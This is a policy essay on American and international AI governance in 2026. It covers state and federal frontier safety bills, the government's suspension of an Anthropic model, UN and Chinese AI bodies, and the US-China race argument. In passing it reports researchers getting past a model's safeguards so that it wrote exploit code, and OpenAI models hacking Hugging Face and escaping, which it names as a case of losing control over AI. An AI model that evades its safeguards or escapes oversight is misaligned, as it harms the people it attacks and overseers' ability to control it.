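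New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments brought it close to California's law, with the same thresholds for compute and revenue. But it gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident, and the maximum fine rises to $3 million after a first violation. It also creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee the developers. Illinois also has a frontier safety law.

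These laws require companies to publish information they might otherwise keep to themselves, and they let a state enforce published safety promises. But each developer decides what its framework says. Neither California nor New York sets a level of danger at which a company may not release a model, and neither requires government testing. The fines are also small. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the smallest in the top class, a $1 million fine is 0.2% of revenue, whereas the EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3%.

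### The FRONTIER Act

The main attempt at a federal safety law began on 4 June, when Obernolte, the Republican who had warned that China would set the standards, released a 269-page draft with Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts. Trahan said it would position the United States "to set the global standard on AI", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Bessent had used the same phrase in April, but Trahan used it to argue for binding regulation. The draft would have fined developers up to $1 million a day for breaking its safety rules and would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years.

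The lawmakers then split up the draft. Its safety rules became the basis of the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which they introduced with four colleagues on 23 July. The bill covers developers that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations. They would have to publish information about their models, write plans for managing severe risks, report safety incidents and submit to review by independent organisations (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The requirement for outside review goes further than California's law, which lets a developer assess itself.

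The bill would also give the Secretary of Commerce emergency power to suspend or restrict the development, internal use or release of a frontier model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The Secretary could therefore act before the developer released the model.

Section 9(b) divides the bill's supporters. As introduced, it would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which are the main subjects of the laws in California and New York. States would keep their rules for companies and people who use AI, their protections for children, their own purchasing rules and their general laws.

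On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a revised version that turns this into "floor preemption", which overrides weaker state laws and leaves stronger ones in place. For example, if Congress gave developers 15 days to report an incident, New York could keep its 72-hour deadline, but a state could not allow 30 days. Trahan's version would also add audits and disclosure for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors with little human involvement. Trahan has not released the full text, and Obernolte has not agreed to the changes. The bill is still in committee and will lapse when this Congress ends in early January unless both chambers pass it first, so its supporters will probably have to reintroduce it.

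### One national rule or many

The case for one national rule is strongest for frontier models. A company trains such a model once and sells it in every state, so a California rule about training affects people in Texas who had no vote on it. A catastrophe would not stop at a state border. The federal government has the intelligence agencies and the technical staff at CAISI, and only it can negotiate with other countries. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that even Fiefia, who opposes broad preemption, told a panel on 1 December that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines.

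The industry more often argues about cost. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), told the same panel that conflicting state rules are hardest on small businesses. Some online safety laws require companies to verify a user's age while restricting the personal data they could use to do it. But the frontier laws exempt small businesses from their main duties, and New York largely copied California's rules. The CCIA also estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that the group's economist expects from faster adoption of AI. The estimate rests on the association's own assumptions and provides little evidence about the cost of rules that apply to a handful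 of developers.

Supporters of state laws reply that Congress has not passed its own AI law. States can try different approaches, and Congress can copy what works, as the June draft did by drawing on the laws of California, New York and Illinois. A weak federal law that overrides state laws could be worse than none. Brad Carson, a former congressman who heads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the June draft would turn the states' minimum standards into "a federal ceiling". The three-year limit did not reassure Fiefia, who said three years "is a lifetime in AI".

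Overriding state safety laws before Congress has replaced them would leave the country with weaker standards than it has now. A federal minimum that states could exceed would avoid this, but companies would still have to follow the strictest state's rules, and someone would have to decide which of two different rules is "more protective". If Congress passed a law with real audits and the power to stop dangerous models, the case for letting states add their own requirements on the same subjects would be much weaker.

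### What the midterms changed

The Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November 2026, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). From January they will run the committees, choose which bills get a vote and have the power to subpoena AI companies and officials. They have little reason to pass a bill that overrides Democratic states' laws, which helps to explain the shift to a floor. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53 as a California state senator, has won a seat in the House.

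Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to reach a final vote, so the Democrats would need at least four Republicans. Trump, who remains president until January 2029, can veto any bill. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber, so if everyone voted, the Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and about 30 Republicans in the House. None of the three speakers on the December panel (an industry lobbyist, a privacy advocate and Fiefia) was confident that Congress would pass a comprehensive AI law within a year.

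The election has made binding American rules more likely, but in the near term they will probably still come from the states. Democrats will hold 30 governorships and have gained full control of six more state governments. Without a federal law, those states could adopt California's rules or write stricter ones, though the Justice Department could sue them.

### A foreign developer with American users

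Like Europe's AI Act, the American frontier laws can reach a foreign company through its sales. SB 53 defines a developer by the model it has trained and does not exempt companies based abroad. PolicySoup's *H.R. 9925 (119th)* (2026) records that the stated purpose of the FRONTIER Act also covers "interstate and foreign commerce". If Alibaba trained a model above the threshold and offered it to Californians, the state could demand a safety framework and incident reports, though a court would first have to find that the company had enough ties to California.

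A foreign company with American offices and large American customers would probably pay a fine, but a startup with only a website could ignore it. Congress can then act against the American firms that connect the startup to its users. In 2024 it passed a law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the American business or lose access to American app stores and hosting companies, and the Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025. Congress could treat a chatbot the same way. MacCarthy's proposed ban on hosting uncertified models relies on the same kind of pressure.

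This would protect many American users, but regulators still couldn't see what happens in the foreign laboratory. An American inspector cannot enter a data centre in Hangzhou without China's consent, and a company there can file a safety report that nobody in Washington can check. A developer with fewer chips may also find a way to train a dangerous model below the compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

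### A model already downloaded

American law has less control over an open-weight model once people have copies. It can still govern Americans who use the model, and the bans that the House chairs want would do so. Congress could also require a company like Airbnb to test a model before using it with customers. Even the original Section 9(b) would leave states free to regulate companies that use AI.

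The frontier laws put duties on developers, who cannot monitor downloaded copies. If a copy of a Moonshot model on a server in Ohio helped someone attack a hospital, SB 53 would usually not require a company that only ran the copy to report the incident. An emergency order against Moonshot would not switch off the copy. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representative Ted Lieu of California plans to promote, would require covered companies to keep the technical ability to shut down their AI systems, but a developer cannot shut down copies of weights it has already released.

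Congress could make it illegal to possess a particular model, but enforcing this would mean searching private computers for a file that is easy to copy and rename. Large companies have compliance departments and would probably obey the law, but the criminals most likely to misuse the model probably would not. The law also would not reach copies abroad. Safety rules for open-weight models are therefore best applied before release, when only the developer's home government can reliably compel the developer to comply.

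### An American model used abroad

The US government has far more control over a closed American model, as foreign users of Claude discovered in June. Anthropic released two versions of the same model on 9 June. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work.

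On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those in the United States and the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

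The Commerce Department used export controls, which normally restrict sales of sensitive goods and technology to other countries. Under these controls, giving a foreigner access to controlled technology inside the United States can also count as an export. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the department's action the first known use of the controls against a particular frontier model on national security grounds.

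Researchers at Amazon had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. With the right prompts, the model identified several software vulnerabilities and in one case wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tested could write the same demonstration, including several of its own older models and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that finding. But if it is correct, the suspension took a popular product from its users without denying attackers this ability, since they could get the same help from a Chinese model.

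On 26 June the government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. According to Newsday (2026), Mythos 5 returned only for American organisations that the government had approved. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, though the filter also stops harmless requests more often. In a letter seen by Reuters, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) adds that Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the restrictions.

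Within 19 days, the American government withdrew a model worldwide and secured new safety commitments from its developer, without asking any other country. It did this soon after an executive order that ruled out mandatory licensing. At the government's request, OpenAI also limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners that month. The government could make that request more easily because it had already shut off a competitor's model, which also made it harder for OpenAI to refuse.

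The government had no published rule, so nobody outside it could say how serious a flaw had to be before a model was withdrawn. Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in a statute. Carson made a similar complaint in MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Orders Anthropic to Suspend Top AI Models* (2026), and he had reason to worry about favouritism, because the administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic over military uses of Claude. Some European lawmakers called the American power a "kill switch" and argued that Europe needed its own AI, which supports MacCarthy's view that such controls make foreign buyers wary.

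### The limits of acting alone

Congress could turn this improvised power into a standard set in law. It could require safety tests, set the level of danger at which a release must stop, and give companies a way to appeal. Because the laboratories are largely in the United States, the law could also apply during training and internal research, where it is unclear whether the EU's AI Act applies. Congress could do all of this without a treaty or China's agreement.

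Such a law would not stop a company in Beijing from training a model with the same dangerous ability and publishing the weights. Chinese developers are so close behind that a danger Congress kept out of American products could appear in a foreign model within a year or so. American companies could use that time to repair vulnerable software, and the government could prepare for other kinds of attack. To prevent the foreign release, Washington would need the cooperation of the government with power over the developer, or some means of pressure strong enough to work without it.

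## Whether international bodies should have authority over AI rules

One way to get that cooperation would be an international organisation with the power to set rules for developers everywhere. The Trump administration rejects this idea. Its fullest explanation is in two speeches by Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser. Parts of the argument are sound, but it supports a narrower conclusion than the administration draws.

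### The argument from sovereignty

According to a United Nations transcript, Kratsios told the UN Security Council on 24 September 2025 that "We totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control". He said the path to a good future with AI lay in "the independence and sovereignty of nations", not in "bureaucratic management".

This position rests on the principle that the people who make rules should be accountable to the people they govern. An American who dislikes a law can vote against the politicians who passed it, and an American company can challenge it in court, but neither can vote out a UN committee. The Lexington Institute's *Kratsios On AI*, a sympathetic commentary, took the speech to mean that the UN would not dictate American AI policy.

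Kratsios criticized bureaucracy more sharply at the Delhi summit in February 2026, saying that AI could not lead to a brighter future if it was "subject to bureaucracies and centralised control", according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). He also argued that a focus on speculative risks protects established companies and keeps developing countries out of the AI economy. He had made a similar objection to differing state laws in July 2025, saying that they burden startups, in CSIS's *Unpacking the White House AI Action Plan with OSTP Director Michael Kratsios* (2025).

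The administration also fears that authoritarian governments would use international bodies to shape the rules. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, it supported "likeminded nations working together" but complained that too many such efforts had produced burdensome regulations or vague codes of conduct. It wrote that others had been "influenced by Chinese companies attempting to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance" (quoted in Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on 'real-world harms'*). In a body where every state has one vote, governments that spy on their own citizens could outvote democracies.

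The administration concludes from all this that the United States should refuse global governance of AI. Trump repeated the refusal on 19 November 2026 at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, but reports differ on whether he opposed "robust" or "globalist" regulation. *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (Bloomberg, in Business Standard) quotes him as opposing "any form of robust regulation", while *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (News, 2026) and *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form* (Daily Sabah) use "globalist". An objection to robust regulation would also cover a strict law passed by Congress, while an objection to globalist regulation restates the sovereignty argument. Trump also said in the speech that AI had "some bad elements" that needed careful management.

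Even if every step of the argument is right, it shows only that Americans should not let a foreign body overrule their government. Showing that the United States should also stay out of bodies that only advise or discuss requires a further argument.

### From endorsement to rejection

The United States used to take part in such bodies. In 2019, during Trump's first term, it endorsed the AI principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies, and in 2020 it helped found the Global Partnership on AI. Kratsios served as chief technology officer in that administration. Under President Biden, the United States signed the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, in which governments including China's agreed that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm. In 2024 it led the first UN General Assembly resolution on AI and signed a Council of Europe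 treaty on AI. The Council is a human rights organisation separate from the EU.

The second Trump administration changed course in stages. At the Paris summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that too much regulation could kill the industry, and the United States declined to sign the summit's declaration. American officials had not yet rejected global governance as such, according to *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. In August 2025 the General Assembly created two new AI bodies by consensus, so no country, including the United States, insisted on a vote. Kratsios gave his Security Council speech a month later.

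The OECD principles, the Bletchley Declaration and the Paris declaration were all non-binding, so a change in legal force does not explain the change in US policy. CSIS points to the administration's belief that global governance slows innovation and the spread of American values, and to its doubts about large-scale risks from AI. At the Security Council, Kratsios listed "so-called existential risk" among "ideological fixations", along with climate catastrophism. But he told CSIS that testing models for biological, chemical and nuclear dangers was critically important, as long as it did not drive all AI policy. Someone who thinks the larger dangers are imaginary will see little benefit in international rules against them, however they are made.

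### What the United Nations set up

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, whom the UN chose from more than 2,600 candidates. They serve three-year terms, until February 2029, as individuals rather than as representatives of their governments. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize, co-chair the panel. The panel's job is to write an annual report that assesses existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects. UN officials compare it with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses research on climate change.

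When the General Assembly appointed the AI panel's members in February 2026, the American representative asked for a recorded vote and called the panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". The Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2. Only Paraguay joined the United States in voting against it, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China.

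The panel published its first report in July. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a Brookings Institution briefing, summarises the findings. The panel found that the length of software tasks AI agents can handle is doubling every four to seven months, while reliable methods of controlling the agents lag behind. It warned that by the time the evidence of a danger is clear, it may be too late to act. But the chairs chose not to make policy recommendations because they thought these would politicise the evidence.

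The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a meeting of governments that companies, scientists and campaigners also attend. It first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, and its co-chair Rein Tammsaar of Estonia counted representatives from 170 countries. It covers only civilian AI. The United States sent a senior adviser from Kratsios's office, who spoke about adoption and economic growth. The Dialogue will meet again in New York in May 2027 and has no mandate to meet after that.

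The panel writes reports and the Dialogue holds discussions, but neither can bind anyone. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, observes that these UN initiatives cannot produce binding law on AI and that nobody there is discussing a treaty. General Assembly resolutions on such subjects are recommendations. The Security Council can order states to act, but the United States can veto such orders. In the debate where Kratsios spoke, Russia's delegate also told the Council that it was the wrong place for most questions about AI.

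A defender of the American position could answer that advice sometimes becomes law. The UN advisory body that proposed the Dialogue in 2024 wanted it to work towards a multilateral framework, and Secretary-General António Guterres called for a global governance system when he opened the July session. The administration is therefore right about the direction many UN officials favor. But a future treaty could bind American companies only if the United States consented. Washington could refuse at that point whether or not it had voted against a panel of scientists, so the vote does little to protect its power to refuse.

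### Whether the UN is too slow

Some of the best evidence for the American view on speed comes from the UN itself. Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, presented the Dialogue as proof that the UN was not "too slow to act", according to IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026). Yet at another meeting in Geneva that week, she said agreement among 193 member states was "almost impossible". Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*, called this one of the summit's most honest admissions.

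The UN panel published its first report about 22 months after the UN's advisers made their recommendation. Based on the panel's estimate of the pace, the length of tasks AI agents could handle doubled between three and five times in that period. The Council of Europe's treaty has also moved slowly. According to Magliveras, no state had ratified it by August 2026, nearly two years after it opened for signature.

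This is a good reason to keep urgent decisions with national governments. The US government took three days to order the suspension of Fable 5 for foreigners, and an assembly of 193 states could not have acted that quickly. But a scientific report does not take such decisions away from the US government. Baerbock herself urged governments and companies not to wait for a common framework before protecting children, and said that smaller groups of countries could act first (Donmez, 2026, in *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm*). National governments can also be slow. Congress still has not passed a frontier safety law.

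### China's organisation

China is building an international body of its own, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, and on 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai, where it will have its headquarters. They included Russia, Brazil, South Africa, Kenya, Indonesia and Serbia. Vietnam, Iran, Brunei, Togo and Sudan signed at the end of July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By mid-August, the Chinese foreign minister counted 38 founding states. None belongs to the G7 group of rich democracies or to the EU. India, which has its own ambitions to speak for developing countries, has stayed out.

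It is less certain whether the organisation legally exists yet. The agreement takes effect after three ratifications. China ratified first, in November (EconoTimes, *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement*, 2026). The Russian news site Klerk.ru (2026) reports that Russia's approval and the agreement itself both took effect on 26 November. That would require a third country to have ratified by then, but Klerk.ru does not name one.

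On paper, China cannot dictate WAICO's decisions, because each member has one vote and decisions need consensus or, failing that, two thirds of those voting. Any state can join, and members can leave with a year's notice. The agreement provides for consultation over disputes but not compulsory arbitration. WAICO covers only civilian AI, and its tasks include coordinating members' AI strategies, governance rules and technical standards. Magliveras thinks it might one day produce binding rules for its members, and that China could then bring those rules into UN discussions.

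China's influence is more likely to come through the work before a vote. Anna Sytnik, a Russian specialist who sits on a BRICS expert council, wrote in Kommersant's *Интеллектуальное большинство* (2026) that equal votes do not guarantee an equal part in preparing decisions. WAICO has no permanent, independent panel of technical experts, and its agreement does not limit the share of funding that can come from one donor. Sytnik comes from a member state friendly to Beijing, so her doubts are harder to dismiss as American suspicion. Her doubts also make WAICO a better example of what the administration fears than the UN panel is, because the panel's members do not represent governments and 117 states approved them in public.

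Many governments have joined for practical reasons. China has promised developing countries centres for applying AI and 5,000 training places, and it will give 30 of these countries a weather warning system. In the consultations before the Global Dialogue, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building (help with skills, equipment and institutions) first, while most other groups ranked safety first. A minister whose country has few data centres may care more about training offers than about who writes the rules for superintelligence.

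The United States is competing for the same governments. In Delhi, according to the White House, Kratsios announced a technology corps of Peace Corps volunteers and a new World Bank fund to help countries adopt AI. The State Department also leads Pax Silica, a non-binding partnership on supply chains for chips, AI and minerals, which had 24 signatories by the end of June, including the EU. Kazakhstan has joined both Pax Silica and WAICO. Sytnik reports that American officials have drafted a warning that countries in both could lose their place in Pax Silica. If they issue it, they will be penalising governments for the kind of independent choice that Kratsios encouraged in Delhi.

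### What absence costs

In an article before the Shenzhen summit, China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, invited the United States to join WAICO, according to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico ahead of APEC summit*. The United States has obvious reasons to decline to join an organisation that a rival designed and will host. The UN bodies are harder to reject on those grounds, since Spain and Costa Rica led the negotiations that created them.

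CSIS argues that American withdrawal leaves a leadership gap that China appears ready to fill, but also that the Dialogue matters less without the country that leads in the technology. These points are in tension, because rules that matter little without the United States would do it little harm. How much Washington loses probably depends on the kind of rule. An agreement on frontier safety that left out OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would miss most of the strongest models. But countries can agree without Washington on what their hospitals and ministries should buy, and American companies would then have to meet terms their government did not help write.

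The Action Plan commits the United States to countering Chinese influence in international governance bodies, which is hard to do from outside them. American diplomats seem to recognise this. According to Digital Watch's *UNGA 80, US rejects a centralised AI rulebook*, they have said the United States will keep pressing in international forums for rules that suit innovation and American values.

American companies have taken part in UN discussions of AI. Microsoft and Meta participated in the launch of the Dialogue in 2025. In July 2026 executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic joined a new UN-backed commission on access to AI, alongside several heads of state. The commission has no regulatory power, but its membership is hard to reconcile with an argument about democratic accountability. American voters did not choose these executives, yet they now have a more senior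 place in some UN discussions of AI than the American government does.

### Whom the rules should answer to

Governments without large AI companies have their own version of the accountability principle. The UN panel found that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%, leaving about 10% for all other countries. At the Security Council debate where Kratsios spoke, Sierra Leone's foreign minister, Timothy Kabba, recalled that European ships had carried Africans into slavery and that gunpowder had killed many more. He said that a few countries and private companies should not hold such power over the rest of the world. If people should have a say in the rules that govern them, they should arguably also have a say over a technology that others build and that could seriously harm them.

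Giving every state a vote would only partly meet this demand. Many governments at the UN do not answer to their own people, and a citizen of India would have a far smaller share of a vote than a citizen of Sierra Leone. The American objection therefore has some force against a world body with binding powers, but much less against letting those countries question the people who build AI systems, which is most of what the Dialogue does.

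The administration also applies the principle unevenly. Its November rule on overseas data centres covers operators in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, according to Business Standard, and nobody in those countries can vote on it. The administration can reply that the chips use American technology and buyers accept the conditions. But the EU makes a similar argument about access to its market, and Kratsios has accused the bloc of holding American companies "over the barrel of a gun".

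Washington suspects Beijing of seeking AI rules that serve its own interests, and others suspect Washington of the same. Chen Xia, a Chinese columnist quoted in Asia Times (2026), accused the United States of using its talks with China to push through global rules that would hold other countries back. Russia's delegate at the Security Council complained that a small group of Western states wanted to decide what counted as responsible use of AI. All of these governments want a say in any common rules and don't want their rivals to write them.

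### Helberg's exception

On 1 June 2026, Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, told an audience in Washington that the administration was "highly skeptical of supranational bodies in the business of governance". (Supranational bodies can make decisions that bind their member states.) But he saw possible benefits in working with other countries on cyberattacks, risks to physical infrastructure, and deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio). He said officials were discussing which "real-world harms" warranted cooperation and had not settled on an approach.

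In his September 2025 speech to the UN General Assembly, Trump proposed an AI system to help enforce the Biological Weapons Convention and said that the UN could play a constructive role.

The distinction is reasonable, because governments can help each other without creating an authority above themselves. It also weakens the case for voting against the UN panel, which has no authority over governments. A scientific assessment of AI risks would help officials decide which harms are real enough to need coordination.

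It is harder to decide which harms would qualify. Kratsios's remark about existential risk suggests that the dangers Sanders's guests discussed in April would be left out, but those dangers are already hard to separate from the ones that would be included. The Hugging Face hack by OpenAI's models was a cybersecurity incident of the kind Helberg had in mind, and also a small example of the loss of control over AI that some people fear. A government that coordinates with others on the hacking will have to discuss why the models escaped.

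Coordination also needs some common international rules. For example, two governments that agree to warn each other of AI cyberattacks have to decide which attacks count, how quickly to report them and what information to share.

### How aviation does it

Governments already share standards for civil aviation and enforce them at home. The Chicago Convention of 1944 recognises each state's complete sovereignty over its airspace. It also created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), now a UN agency. ICAO's council of member states adopts minimum standards on matters such as pilots' licences and airworthiness. A government that departs from a standard must tell ICAO, so that other countries know. ICAO audits how well governments supervise aviation, but it cannot ground a plane or fine an airline.

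The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) sets international aviation standards, but national regulators apply them. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies American aircraft, and other ICAO members must recognise its certificates as long as American requirements meet the international minimum. The FAA also checks whether foreign regulators meet ICAO's standards. In May 2021 it found that Mexico's did not, and it barred Mexican airlines from adding new services to the United States until September 2023.

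China belongs to ICAO, and a Chinese official, Fang Liu, ran its secretariat from 2015 to 2021. Beijing's influence has had effects, above all keeping Taiwan out of the organisation's meetings, so the administration's worry about international bodies has some basis. But that influence has never given China control over which aircraft the FAA certifies.

An AI version could start with agreed tests for a few dangers, such as a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks on its own. CAISI would test American models under American law, and Washington could keep out products from countries whose testers did poor work. Kratsios came close to part of this idea in the 2025 CSIS interview, when he raised the possibility of a "coherent, multi-country understanding" of how best to test models, though he called it an open scientific question.

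A system like the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) would be harder to make work for AI than for aircraft. Aviation regulators have learned from decades of crashes, while AI testers have struggled to get consistent scores from the same model. A new ICAO standard typically takes about two years, and by then developers would have replaced most of the AI models that prompted it. Enforcement would also be harder. A government can inspect a foreign plane when it lands or refuse to let it in, and an airline that loses access to American airports loses money. A developer can publish a model's weights online without a foreign government's permission, so enforcement would depend on the developer's home government, which for many of the best open-weight models is China's.

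## The argument from competition with China

American officials who oppose strict AI rules often give China as the reason. According to The Indian Express' *US President Donald Trump says AI risks can be managed*, President Trump told CBS in early November 2026, "I don't mind guardrails", but said he did not want regulations that would put the United States in "a deep second position" behind China. This is the race argument, that the United States must not accept limits on AI because China would gain from them.

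1. A lead in AI brings decisive military or economic power.
2. Safety rules would cost the United States its lead.
3. China would not accept comparable limits.
4. So the United States should not bind itself, or let China influence its rules.

Trump put the point about power most bluntly when he wrote on 14 September, "Whoever wins AI, wins!" (Yeni Şafak's *Trump claims 'sick conspiracy' on AI benefits China, touts US regulatory power*). Bessent said that if China took the lead, "nothing else would matter". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, has said that the United States is only six to nine months ahead, so "every month counts" (80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*). In September he told Fox News that China had "already rejected" a slowdown and that nobody could verify its promises (Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation*, 2026). Vice President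 JD Vance takes a milder line and wants to "regulate smartly" while keeping the advantage over China.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, accepts part of the argument. He fears a Chinese lead as much as Bessent does, but he wants American companies to slow down. Xue Lan, one of Sanders's guests in April, denied that there was a race.

### How far ahead the United States is

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds that Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average, measured by public release dates. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that this understates the American lead, because Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models internal for months, and suggests adding about two months to the estimate.

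The American lead is short for a country whose top laboratories have roughly 16 times as much computing power as China's. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated from past trends that this much extra compute should put the American laboratories about 13 months ahead. It thinks Chinese developers make up about six and a half of those months through distillation.

To distil a model, a developer sends it a very large number of prompts and trains another model on the answers. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. American companies object when a competitor distils their models without permission, because the competitor gets some of the benefit of an expensive training run while paying only for the queries.

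Anthropic reported in February that Chinese companies had collected about 16 million exchanges with its models, with the startup MiniMax responsible for roughly 13 million. The accusations grew in September. According to ChinaTalk, Alibaba collected 151 million exchanges in a campaign aimed at software engineering and other long tasks, and the phone maker Xiaomi collected its customers' coding sessions. The US government has also accused China of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract American capabilities. The Chinese government replied that the United States wanted a "monopoly of the AI industry".

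These counts measure the size of the effort, not how much the Chinese models gained from it. IFP had little evidence to rely on, including distillation experiments by the Chinese company DeepSeek, so its estimate of six and a half months is rough. ChinaTalk suspects the total benefit of following is larger. A laboratory that trails by a few months can also buy last year's training data cheaply, read about methods that worked, or steal secrets.

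Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and try to detect bulk extraction. Anthropic says early evidence suggests this has cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99%. But resellers in China still offer access to Claude through foreign proxies. Hiding the reasoning also does little to protect programming ability, because a customer can see the code a model writes and test whether it runs.

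### What a lead can do

A seven-month lead on benchmarks does not by itself give one country power over another. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, points out that the United States could have the best model for mathematics while China has AI in more factories, vehicles and phones. He thinks a lead matters when it changes what one side can do to the other. China would have a serious advantage if it had a system that could attack American weapons and infrastructure, and American systems could neither detect the attacks nor recover from them. Even AI-guided drones need minerals, factories, trained crews and supply lines.

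In cybersecurity, a few months could matter a great deal. 80,000 Hours, which publishes research and podcasts on global problems, describes Anthropic's Claude Mythos as the first model to raise serious national security concerns, and says that a Chinese equivalent is expected within months. Until then, the country with the stronger model can repair its own software or break into someone else's. This temporary advantage supports Sacks's view that months count, but not the permanent advantage that Trump's slogan implies.

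A short lead could become a lasting one if AI speeds up AI research. Each model would then help build the next, and a company six months ahead might extend its lead. In May, Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* argued that democracies could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months, and that this would also help them engage China on safety. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it was increasingly able to build its successors.

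Yet Amodei also warns that this process could move too fast for people to control the systems. Bauschard sees a contradiction, since Amodei fears that AI will escape human control but assumes it will obey the Chinese government. Both fears can be reasonable, because nobody knows which will come true. But they weaken the case for rushing, since a country gains decisive power from AI only if the AI does what the country wants.

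A very large American lead could also provoke the war it is supposed to deter. Brundage and Werner (2025), in *America First Meets Safety First*, warn that if Chinese leaders saw American AI as a threat to their rule, they might cut corners on safety, speed up plans to invade Taiwan or attack the supply of chips. They also doubt that the United States can keep very advanced AI to itself, because Chinese engineers have the skill to build it and Washington can only delay their access to more compute.

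### What safety rules would cost

The United States has so few binding safety rules that there is little direct evidence of how much they slow American developers. American companies have kept their lead under California's SB 53, but that law mostly requires paperwork, so this is weak evidence of how much stricter rules would slow them.

How much a rule would reduce the American lead over China depends heavily on what it restricts. If Congress made the government's voluntary 30-day review compulsory and every developer had to wait the full 30 days, American models would reach customers a month later. The delay would not accumulate with each new model, because developers could train the next one during the wait. So the rule would take about a month off a seven-month lead in public releases, and perhaps nothing off the lead in what the laboratories have already built.

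ChinaTalk argues that waiting longer to release models could help the United States keep its lead. If American companies held each model back for six more months, Chinese developers would have to wait six more months to learn from it through distillation. The gap between the two countries' public models might then stay about the same. American companies would lose some revenue, but not all of it would go to Chinese competitors. The argument fails if Chinese spies steal the models during the wait, and it depends on distillation being as useful as IFP thinks.

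Limits on compute, or on using AI to automate research, would reduce the American lead more. Even then, the loss would be smaller than it looks, because each further step in ability takes several times as much compute as the last. If the lead grows with the logarithm of the compute ratio, halving the American advantage from 16 times to 8 would cut IFP's figure of 13 months by a quarter, to just under 10. After accounting for distillation, the Americans would be about three to five months ahead. This calculation is rough, but it fits ChinaTalk's conclusion that such limits would shrink the lead without eliminating it.

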